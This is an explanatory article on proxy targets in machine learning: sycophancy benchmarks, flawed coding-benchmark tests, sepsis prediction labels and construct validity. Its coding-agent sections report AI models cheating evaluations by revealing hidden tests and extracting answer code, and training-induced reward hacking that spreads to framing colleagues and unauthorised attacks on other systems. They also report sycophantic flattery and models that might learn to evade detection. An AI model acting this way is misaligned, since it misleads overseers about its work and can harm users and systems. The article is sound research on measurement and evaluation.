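The sycophancy tests will help only if they resemble the conversations in which the problem occurs. A model can pass a test of whether it changes its answers or feedback to suit the user's stated opinion and still encourage someone to quit their job on impulse. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that training models on user feedback hardly changed their scores on two standard sycophancy benchmarks of this kind.

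In its first post, OpenAI also said it planned to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily and to let people choose among several default personalities. The experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues give reasons to doubt both measures. Over three weeks, people consistently rated the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful than the neutral one and felt increasingly understood by it, so a reward for satisfaction measured after three weeks could still favour sycophancy. Most people also chose the sycophantic style when they were given a choice.

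Later measurements suggest that sycophancy persists but has not clearly increased. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy. But Naveed and Fain found that GPT-5.4-mini, a later OpenAI model, agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark when it had no special instructions. On another, which repeatedly challenged its answers, its accuracy was 59.6%. Instructions to put accuracy first raised this to 81.9%, but people rated this version less respectful, less satisfying and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. A company choosing between the two by user ratings would therefore reject the more accurate version.

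## Coding agents judged by whether tests pass

Developers often train and evaluate coding agents, AI systems that read, edit and run code, on whether their work passes automated tests. They do this because passing tests seems to be a firmer target than user approval, since the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. But it is still only a proxy for good code. Some tests reject correct work and others accept bad work, so test results can understate or overstate an agent's ability.

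### From a bug report to hidden tests

When people find a problem in open-source software, they usually describe it in a report called an issue. A programmer then submits a pull request that fixes it, often with tests to check the fix. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, turned issues from 12 Python projects into tasks for AI systems.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the benchmark scores agents. The agent receives an issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass if the patch has not broken anything else. The agent succeeds only if every test passes.

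When a coding agent is asked to fix an issue, the goal is a fix that the project could use, but the target is passing hidden tests. Whoever wrote those tests wanted to check one particular fix and had no reason to allow for every other solution.

The same tests can supply a training reward. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward of 1 for a patch that passes every test and 0 otherwise. In the training method used there, the model attempts each task eight times, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. If two of the eight pass, the average is 0.25, so the passing attempts are 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. If all eight fail, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task.

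Now suppose all eight patches are correct, but the tests accept only the two that happen to give a new function the expected name. Training would then favour those two over six equally good fixes. Collections of training tasks offer little protection against this, because developers usually add a task after checking only that the old code fails the tests and the original programmer's fix, known as the reference fix, passes them.

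### Correct fixes that fail

OpenAI tried to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench in 2024. Expert engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, three per problem, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026, progress on this set had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were causing the remaining failures.

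OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description of at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had various other faults.

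One issue was a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The hidden tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another task, the tests covered all three problems fixed in the original pull request, but the description given to the agent covered only one.

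The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

A developer who saw only the scores would mistake these failures for execution errors. Ng's test can also mislead here, because it requires an output better than the agent's, and the reference fix may be no better than the patch that failed. The reference fix scores 1 and the patch scores 0, which suggests that the target is sound and the agent fell short, but somebody has to read the patch to know whether the reference fix is better.

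Flawed tests can also favour a model that has memorised details of the tasks over one that is better at repairing code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

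OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It then withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, not counting any broken tasks that the filter missed.

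A separate audit, described in the online post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. The two estimates are compatible because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests were too lenient.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 of those 80.3 points come from broken tasks, because a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%. Models might pass broken tasks because the tests are lenient, because they guessed correctly, or because they memorized the solution.

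Training tasks have the same fault. Zhang and colleagues used two AI systems to audit the SWE-Gym collection for suspicious test requirements. The systems then wrote alternative fixes that followed the issue, and the audit counted a fault only if the tests rejected one of these fixes. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected a correct fix. In one training set of 512 tasks, the share was 74% among tasks that a small model never solved in eight attempts, and 20% among those it sometimes solved.

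These figures depend on AI judgements of which alternative fixes are reasonable. When two of the researchers checked 45 of the flagged requirements, they agreed that 33 went beyond what the issue and the existing code specified.

Their experiment with repaired tasks is stronger evidence. They added the missing requirement to the issue and left almost all the tests as they were. The small model then passed an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts at each repaired task, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. In one task, a single added sentence raised its passes from zero to seven. The model had the skill to solve that task but lacked information that the tests required.

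### Bad patches that pass

Zhang and colleagues also looked for wrong patches among 1,854 that had passed. They counted a patch as wrong only if both AI systems judged it incorrect and a short program showed that it had broken something that used to work. By this strict rule, 26.1% were wrong. Another 37.3% were neither confirmed wrong nor judged correct by both systems, so the true share may be much higher.

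METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with human review in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the tests in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand. Four had passed every test, but none of the 15 was ready to merge into the project's main code.

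One of those four did not correctly implement the main function. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch usable. The original programmers took 1.3 hours per task on average, so the agent's work may still have been useful. But four patches are too few for a reliable rate, and the reviewers did not run the projects themselves.

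METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a larger study that addressed both problems. Four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had merged years earlier. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

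The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had once accepted all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests after this adjustment, and 34.9 points lower without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests, even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

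Some rejected patches did not solve the issue or broke other code, while others only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. The second kind is a target error only if users care about style and conventions. Maintainers of large projects do, because other people will work with the code for years, but someone writing a program to use once may not. METR also points out that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after review, so the results don't show that the agents were unable to write acceptable code.

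METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. When it checked 31 failed patches, it found that valid work had failed the tests on only 1 of 27 issues. The apparent conflict with OpenAI's audit may arise because METR's sample was small and not random, and because a flawed test makes no difference to a patch that is wrong anyway. OpenAI also chose problems that a strong model kept failing, where flawed tests are likely to explain more of the failures.

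Automated repair programs that predate language models had similar trouble. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of two such programs in which wrong patches that passed the tests vastly outnumbered correct ones. When the programs stopped at an early patch that passed, letting them consider more kinds of patch reduced the number of correct repairs they found, just as searching more widely for the most probable translation produced worse results.

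### Three time horizons for one model

An agent can also pass by cheating. METR counts exploiting a bug in the evaluation or using a method the task forbids as cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code to reveal the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Like the boat in CoastRunners, it scored without doing what the designers wanted.

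METR tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The result depended on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
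| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three are for the same model on the same tasks. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement.

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, so it measures how often the model completes a task within the rules. This may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can get a passing score by any means. That is useful to someone worried about what the model might do to a poorly protected system, but it is weak evidence of how well the model can write software.

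Discarding the attempts removes more evidence from some tasks than from others. It left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours. Additional honest attempts at those tasks would narrow the interval, but they would not settle whether a forbidden solution should count, because that depends on what the reader wants to know.

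A capability score like this should therefore be reported with the rate of cheating and the rule for counting it. But METR can only apply the rule to cheating it detects, and it believes the wording of the instructions also affects how often a model cheats. To judge the model's overall ability, METR relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the post, but METR says it did not change its conclusions because of their review.

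### Side effects of rewarding cheating

When a model can cheat the tests in a training task, cheating earns the full reward, and training makes it more common. This is reward hacking, or earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend and do not want. The target is at fault by Ng's test, because an honest solution scores no higher than a successful cheat.

The damage may extend beyond coding tasks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat in its own coding environments also became misaligned in unrelated tests. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce this result at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained four openly available models on programming problems whose tests could be cheated in three ways.

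In one version, the instructions described the cheats and asked the models not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat in most of the training settings. In another version, the instructions did not mention the cheats, but the models first trained on about 70,000 artificial documents that described them. Two of the four then learned to cheat.

The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. One small model reached an overall misalignment score of 12.8%, mostly because it was willing to frame a colleague in 65% of attempts at one test. A larger model from the same family scored about 6%. Some models became more misaligned after reading the documents, before they had received any reward for cheating. In a third version, which combined the documents with the instructions, one model became less misaligned than its comparison model. Reward hacking can therefore have wider effects,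 but their size depends heavily on the model and how it is trained.

In a later Anthropic study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, the size of Claude Opus. They used 80 environments from Anthropic's own training that they knew to be open to cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke rules and made unauthorised attacks on other computer systems to get a better score. It never made such attacks before this training.

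The model misbehaved mainly when there was a grader. It appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or in which misbehaviour would not have raised its score, so ordinary tests of its conduct would not have revealed the problem. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for this tendency to work out what a grader rewards and act accordingly.

Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking is a plausible contributor to recent security incidents involving AI agents. They deliberately chose flawed environments, and describe the model as a plausible picture of what might have happened if Anthropic had not worked to prevent and detect cheating. Comparing the model before and after training also cannot, on its own, separate the effect of cheating from the effect of more training.

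### Better tests and human review

Better tests are the obvious remedy, and Zhang and colleagues found that removing flawed ones helps. They trained one copy of a 9-billion-parameter model on 512 original tasks and another on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. Averaged over three runs, the copy trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on new problems from SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. Both benchmarks also contain flawed tests, so these gains measure improvement only roughly.

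Some developers use an easier remedy and drop tasks that a model never solves, many of which have flawed tests. This did not work, because a task on which all eight attempts fail already has almost no effect on training. The filter keeps the flawed tasks that the model sometimes solves, which do affect training. These accounted for about a fifth of the groups of attempts from which the model could learn.

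Zhang and colleagues also added tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong patches they had found, and the average training reward on those tasks fell by 13 points. Patches from the earlier training lost about as many points under the same tests, so the model had not become worse. A developer who watched only the reward could easily mistake the improved target for a decline in the model. Scores on new problems did not change detectably, though tests that also accept wrong patches might miss this kind of improvement.

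Wu and colleagues warn that additional tests can expose missed faults but also reject valid alternative fixes, especially when the tests take their expected results from the reference fix. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) score sets of tests on whether they accept correct patches as well as whether they reject incorrect ones, using a benchmark of 619 tasks and 82,579 candidate patches. They report that using these scores to choose training examples also improved models' repairs on three coding benchmarks.

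Rewriting the issue to state what the tests require avoids making the tests stricter, but it is hard to do without giving away the solution. Only 184 of Zhang and colleagues' 588 attempts passed their checks. Rewriting also makes the task less like ordinary programming, where people have to work with incomplete descriptions.

Human review can cover things that tests miss, such as readability, but reviewers also make mistakes. Many flawed tests got through the human screening that produced SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers also disagree with past decisions, accepting only 68% of human patches that had already been merged. A person's judgement of a single patch is therefore a noisy target, even if the average over many patches is informative.

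Review is also too slow to replace tests as a training reward. Each of Zhang and colleagues' training runs produced 10,240 patches (80 steps, with 16 tasks per step and eight attempts per task). At ten minutes per patch, reviewing one run of this fairly small model would take about 1,700 hours. Developers could train another model to imitate the reviewers, but the coding agent could then exploit that model's errors, as happens with other learned rewards.

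People can instead review a sample of patches and keep their judgements out of training. They can also monitor an agent's written reasoning for signs of cheating and keep what they find out of training. METR praises OpenAI for not training its model against what that reasoning reveals, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR also found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice more serious misbehaviour too. METR says it could become more worried if future models cheated much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

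## How each failure appears in evaluation, and why a wrong target can stay hidden

People discovered the faults in these systems in very different ways. The table compares the cases, with the two game-playing agents in separate rows.

| Case | Score on the target | Result by the goal | Effect of more data or optimisation | What exposed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-care algorithm | Good | Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score | Extra inputs improved cost prediction but found fewer high-need patients | Health records |
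| Google Flu Trends | Poor | Poor | Regular refitting to new CDC reports fixed most of the error | The CDC's weekly reports |
| Translation by highest probability | Higher with better search | Often blank when the search was perfect | Wider search eventually made translations worse | Exact search |
| Racing boat | Above human players | Did not finish the race | More training would still have rewarded circling | Watching it play |
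| Coin agent | High in training, poor once the coin moved | Ran past the coin | More levels of the same kind would not help, but a few with moved coins did | Moving the coin |
| Language model with a learned reward | Kept rising | Rose, then fell | More comparisons helped, but more optimisation eventually did harm | A gold model or known answers |
| GPT-4o update | Good in the A/B test | Flattered users and encouraged rash acts | OpenAI published no such comparison | Expert testers, then public use |
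| Coding agents | Too low on some tasks, too high on others | Tests rejected good fixes and accepted bad ones | Training on repaired tasks helped | People reading the patches |

### When execution errors show and target errors hide

The first two rows suggest that evaluation reveals execution errors but misses target errors. This almost follows from the definitions, since a score on the target measures execution error but not target error.

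The rule fails for CoinRun because it works only when the test covers the conditions in which the system will be used. Testing the agent on new levels with the coin in its usual place would not have revealed its execution error, just as testing the first flu model on one more ordinary winter did not reveal that model's error.

Flawed coding tests are an exception to the rule that a low score means poor execution. When a test rejects a correct fix, the score is low because the target is wrong. The boat's target error was easier to recognise, because anyone who watched the game, rather than only the points, could see that the boat was not racing.

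In machine translation, one error concealed the other, because the search errors kept the blank translations out of sight.

A test can expose an execution error only if it includes the conditions that cause the error. A target error shows up in testing only if someone judges the results by something other than the target.

### Two worlds with the same test results

Suppose a hospital wants to find patients with a serious infection. It has no reliable record of who was infected, so it trains a model to predict which patients doctors will treat for infection. It then tests the model on 1,000 new patients. The model predicts a 40% chance of treatment for each of 200 patients and a 5% chance for each of the other 800.

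In a hypothetical world A, doctors treat exactly the patients who are infected. In world B, they treat many uninfected patients and miss many infected ones.

| Model's prediction | Patients | Treated, in both worlds | Infected in world A | Infected in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| 5% | 800 | 40 | 40 | 100 |

The model is perfectly calibrated in both worlds, because doctors treat 40% of the first group and 5% of the second. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), a common measure of accuracy, is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model's AUROC for predicting treatment is 0.77 in both worlds.

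For infection, the AUROC is still 0.77 in world A but only 0.48 in world B, where low-scoring patients are slightly more likely to be infected than high-scoring ones (12.5% compared with 10%). A hospital in world B that sent its specialists to the high-scoring patients would do worse than if it chose patients at random.

The hospital cannot tell from its test which world it is in. It calculates every accuracy or calibration figure from the inputs, predictions and labels, which are the same in both worlds. Testing another million patients would make the figures more precise, but they would still be the same in both worlds.

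Having specialists carefully examine 50 patients from each group would be far more useful. In world A, they would expect to find about 20 infections in the high-scoring group and 2 or 3 in the low-scoring group. In world B, they would expect about 5 and 6, respectively.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give a simpler example of when more data helps. They write a measurement of someone's height as

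ĥ_n = h + ε_n,

where h is the true height and ε_n is the error in the nth measurement. If the errors average zero, as they might with a good ruler, the average of many measurements approaches h. But people tend to overstate their height on dating websites, and men do so more than women. Averaging a million dating profiles would give a very precise figure that was still too high. A label that differs systematically from the goal has the same problem.

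Good test results are therefore no evidence either way about whether the label is right. They are still useful, because in world A they measure how well the hospital's model finds infections.

### Correlation that fades, and evaluators with the same fault

Developers sometimes check a proxy against a measure they trust more, but they do it too early. The two may correlate strongly on ordinary outputs, but Pan and colleagues found that the correlation can weaken during training as optimisation gets stronger. A check needs to use outputs from the finished system, especially those the proxy scores highest.

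A second evaluator is little help if it makes the same mistakes as the target, as happened with OpenAI's A/B test and with the neural metrics in Kovacs and colleagues' translation study.

A small calculation shows how misleading agreement can be. Let the target be M = G + S + e₁ and the second measurement N = G + S + e₂, where S is a fault they share and e₁ and e₂ are separate errors. Suppose all the parts are independent, G has a variance of 1, each separate error has a variance of 0.5, and S has a variance of s. Then

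correlation of M with N = (1 + s)/(1.5 + s)

correlation of M with G = 1/√(1.5 + s).

With no shared fault, the two measurements correlate at 0.67, and the target correlates with the goal at 0.82. If s is 3, the correlation between the measurements rises to 0.89, while the target's correlation with the goal falls to 0.47. A developer who took agreement as a sign of quality would therefore prefer the pair with the shared fault.

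### Outcomes recorded only for some cases

A bank learns whether people repay their loans only if it lends to them. Suppose it approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them default. The default rate among its borrowers is 5%, but the bank doesn't know how many of the other 400 would have defaulted. The rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 3%, if none of them would have, to 43%, if all of them would have.

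A held-out test set does not solve this, because it also contains only approved applicants. If the model wrongly rejects reliable people, the bank never records the repayments that would reveal the mistake. The bank can approve a small random sample of the applicants the model would reject. It will lose money on some of them, but it will learn how often the rejected group repays.

The same gap appears wherever somebody's decision determines whether an outcome enters the data, as with the laboratory results in the health-care study.

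Sometimes the label records a decision, such as an arrest. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS, a tool American courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. This definition includes arrests of innocent people and leaves out crimes that never lead to an arrest. Even a model that predicted this label perfectly would partly be predicting what the police will do.

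### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, sells a model that scores each patient's risk several times an hour and can alert staff. Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic built the label for the original version from cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the start of each case to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

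Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who later tested the model, said it predicted sepsis "recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians". Antibiotics were also one of the model's inputs, so an order for them could raise a patient's score even though the doctor who placed the order already suspected an infection.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, using a definition of sepsis based on official criteria. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Patients whom the model flagged and who had not received timely antibiotics made up only 7% of those with sepsis.

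According to Malcom, Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, and said the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. That makes the gap look like target error. But the Michigan hospital supplied none of the training data, so part of the gap may be execution error from using the model in a new place. Comparing the two sets of figures cannot separate these causes.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, ran a better-controlled comparison on 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They kept the model, patients and definition of sepsis the same and changed only which predictions they counted.

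| Predictions counted | AUROC | Alerted patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. An evaluation that uses predictions made up to the time patients met the formal criteria therefore includes many from after doctors had begun to act, and the model did no better than guessing before that point.

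Relying on doctors' orders may not explain the whole drop, because the model also has less information early in a hospital stay. Kamran and colleagues compared it with a simple model that did not use doctors' orders. The simple model's AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so more than half of the drop might have happened without any reliance on orders. The scoring method may also have contributed, because it used each patient's highest score, and a patient has fewer chances to reach a high score in a shorter period. Whatever the cause, the original model gave doctors at this hospital little useful warning.

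In 2022, Epic released a revised model that changed the label to Sepsis-3, an international definition. According to Epic's statement in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review), that definition did not exist when the company developed its first model. Hospitals can also adjust the new version to their own data.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the revision on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. It was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians recognised the illness, so the new version was much better at warning doctors early. It also raised many false alarms, and staff would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who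 developed sepsis within 12 hours.

The new label still depends on doctors' decisions. In hospital records, Sepsis-3 requires signs of organ damage and a suspected infection, and a suspected infection means someone took a culture and gave antibiotics. If nobody suspected an infection, the patient does not count as a case. The same study left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site because the patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count, without which the model is unreliable. The alerts may also have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that define a case, although the overall sepsis rate did not rise.

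In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this last problem by running the revised model without showing its scores to staff. Among the same 198,494 encounters, they counted 5,832 sepsis cases under Sepsis-3 (AUROC 0.89), 3,881 under a CDC definition (AUROC 0.85) and 2,366 under a definition based on Medicare's quality rules (AUROC 0.94). A hospital's view of the model therefore depends partly on which definition it prefers.

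Their evidence on early warning is mixed. They conclude that performance did not fall significantly before doctors recognised sepsis. But when they counted only predictions from before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Another measure of accuracy improved, possibly because this restriction changed the mix of patients. The revised model probably gives doctors some new information, but how much seems to vary between hospitals.

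A model that predicts Sepsis-3 perfectly might still alert doctors too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) asked 153 clinicians to read descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, the clinicians recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. People may act sooner on a written case than on a busy ward, but the gap suggests that patients meet the definition after doctors want help.

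### Construct validity

Social scientists have long studied construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people use it to measure. Jacobs and Wallach apply the social scientists' methods to computer systems. A construct is something that nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness. Its operationalisation is the measurable quantity that stands in for it, such as changes in students' test scores. Construct and operationalisation correspond closely to goal and target.

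In another of their examples, Britain's Universal Credit benefits system estimated people's monthly income from their pay over a rolling one-month period. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so lose benefits they needed. The payments were recorded correctly, but their total was not the person's monthly income.

Construct validity has several parts. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) summarises seven that Jacobs and Wallach describe, and some of them translate into practical questions about the health-care algorithm:

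- Content validity: does the label cover all the important parts of health need?
- Convergent validity: does cost agree with other measures of need, such as laboratory results?
- Discriminant validity: what else does cost measure, such as access to care?
- Consequential validity: what happens to patients when a hospital uses cost to choose them?

A well-calibrated cost model could fail on every one of these. Researchers have begun to ask the same questions about tests of AI systems. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies convergent and discriminant validity to 56 benchmarks, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines language models used as judges.

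*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review. For it, 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. About a third compared the results with those from another benchmark of something similar, and 31.2% compared them with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

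Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These methods help readers judge whether a difference between two models' scores could be due to chance, but not whether the benchmark measured the right thing.

The choice of questions can also narrow what a benchmark tests without anyone noticing. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is a poor guide to how it will handle large numbers.

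These percentages describe what papers reported, so they are only a rough guide to how many benchmarks are valid. A benchmark may be valid even if its paper offers no evidence of that, and the evidence a paper does offer may be weak. The reviewers also agreed only moderately when two of them assessed the same paper. Still, nearly half the papers gave no evidence for the main assumption behind the score.

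### Checks that can reveal a wrong target

Six kinds of check can provide the information that an ordinary held-out test lacks.

| Check | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Second measurement | A different measure of the goal, at least for a sample | It has the same fault as the target |
| Label swapping | Several possible labels for the same cases | All the labels are poor |
| Optimisation sweep | Versions optimised to different degrees, and a separate measure of the goal | The harm begins beyond the strongest version tested |
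| Optimization Verification test | A target that can score any output, and an output known to be better | The supposedly better output is not better |
| Expert review | People who can recognise good work | Reviewers disagree, or managers overrule them |
| Randomised trial | Random assignment, many cases and a meaningful outcome | The trial is too small, or the outcome is another poor proxy |

A second measurement is often the most direct check. Even one far too expensive to use for training can work, because a modest sample may be enough, as in the hospital with two possible worlds. The sample should include cases the system would reject as well as those it would choose, or it will have the same gap as the bank's records.

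Label swapping is an easy way to find out whether the choice of label matters. If models trained on different labels select nearly the same people, the developer doesn't need to worry about the choice among those labels. If they select different people, as the cost and illness models did, the developer still has to decide which label is better, and can't do so from test scores on those labels.

An optimisation sweep can catch problems that are absent from a weaker version of the system. But Pan and colleagues saw sudden changes, so a smooth curve up to one level of optimisation does not guarantee that the curve will stay smooth at the next. Developers should test with at least as much optimisation as they plan to use, and repeat the sweep before using more.

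Developers could apply the Optimization Verification test even to the health-care algorithm by treating a list of patients as one output. A list of sicker patients would serve the programme's purpose better but account for less of the total cost, so the target is at fault. The test depends on correctly judging which output is better, which is its weakness when coding tests are flawed.

Expert review works best for faults visible in a single output, such as flattery, and is much less useful for faults that appear only in averages, such as the racial disparity in the health-care scores.

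A randomised trial comes closest to testing the goal, because it compares what happens to people with and without the system. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, reports a trial of an alert based on Epic's original sepsis model. Emergency patients whose care providers could see the alert received antibiotics sooner, and on average spent more days alive and out of hospital, than patients who received usual care. The model had poor accuracy in Michigan, but a trial tests the whole arrangement, including how staff respond, and an inaccurate alert could still help if it made them look at patients sooner. Another hospital might not get the same benefit. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which the model did not reduce the time to antibiotics.

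Trials of rare or serious outcomes also have to be very large. Suppose 10% of sepsis patients die and an alert reduces this to 9%. A trial would need about 13,500 sepsis patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The 2026 study of four health systems recorded only 7,401 sepsis cases in total.

Simply comparing death rates before and after a hospital introduces an alert is easier but less reliable. Dutta and colleagues describe one such study, in which the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44%. The study identified patients from billing codes, and Dutta and colleagues warn that staff may have started to record milder cases. That would lower the death rate among recorded cases even if no additional patients survived.

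### Whether every second measurement is another proxy

One could object that these checks are also proxies, and that if every measurement needs another to check it, the checking never ends. Chronic conditions stand in for health, maintainers' opinions for good code, and even days out of hospital for a patient's wellbeing.

No measurement is final, but an imperfect second measurement is still useful if its faults differ from the target's. If cost and laboratory results disagree about who is ill, at least one of them is wrong, and researchers can investigate why. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both may have the same fault.

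With three measurements, it is sometimes possible to estimate how well each one follows the goal without observing the goal at all. Suppose that the target M and two other measurements, N and P, each follow the goal in a straight-line relationship, and that their errors are independent. Then the correlation between any two of them is the product of their correlations with the goal, and so

(correlation of M with G)² = r_MN × r_MP / r_NP,

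where r_MN is the correlation between M and N, and so on. If M has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others, and they have a correlation of 0.64 with each other, the answer is 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.64 = 0.25. The target's correlation with the goal is therefore 0.5, while N and P each have a correlation of 0.8.

The method's main weakness is that it assumes errors are independent, which the three correlations cannot test. If N and P agree partly because they share a fault, the formula makes them look better than they are and M look worse. Researchers therefore need measurements that would go wrong for different reasons, such as blood tests and billing records rather than two sets of billing records. Bean and colleagues mention that researchers are exploring a related method, factor analysis, to separate the abilities that benchmarks measure together.

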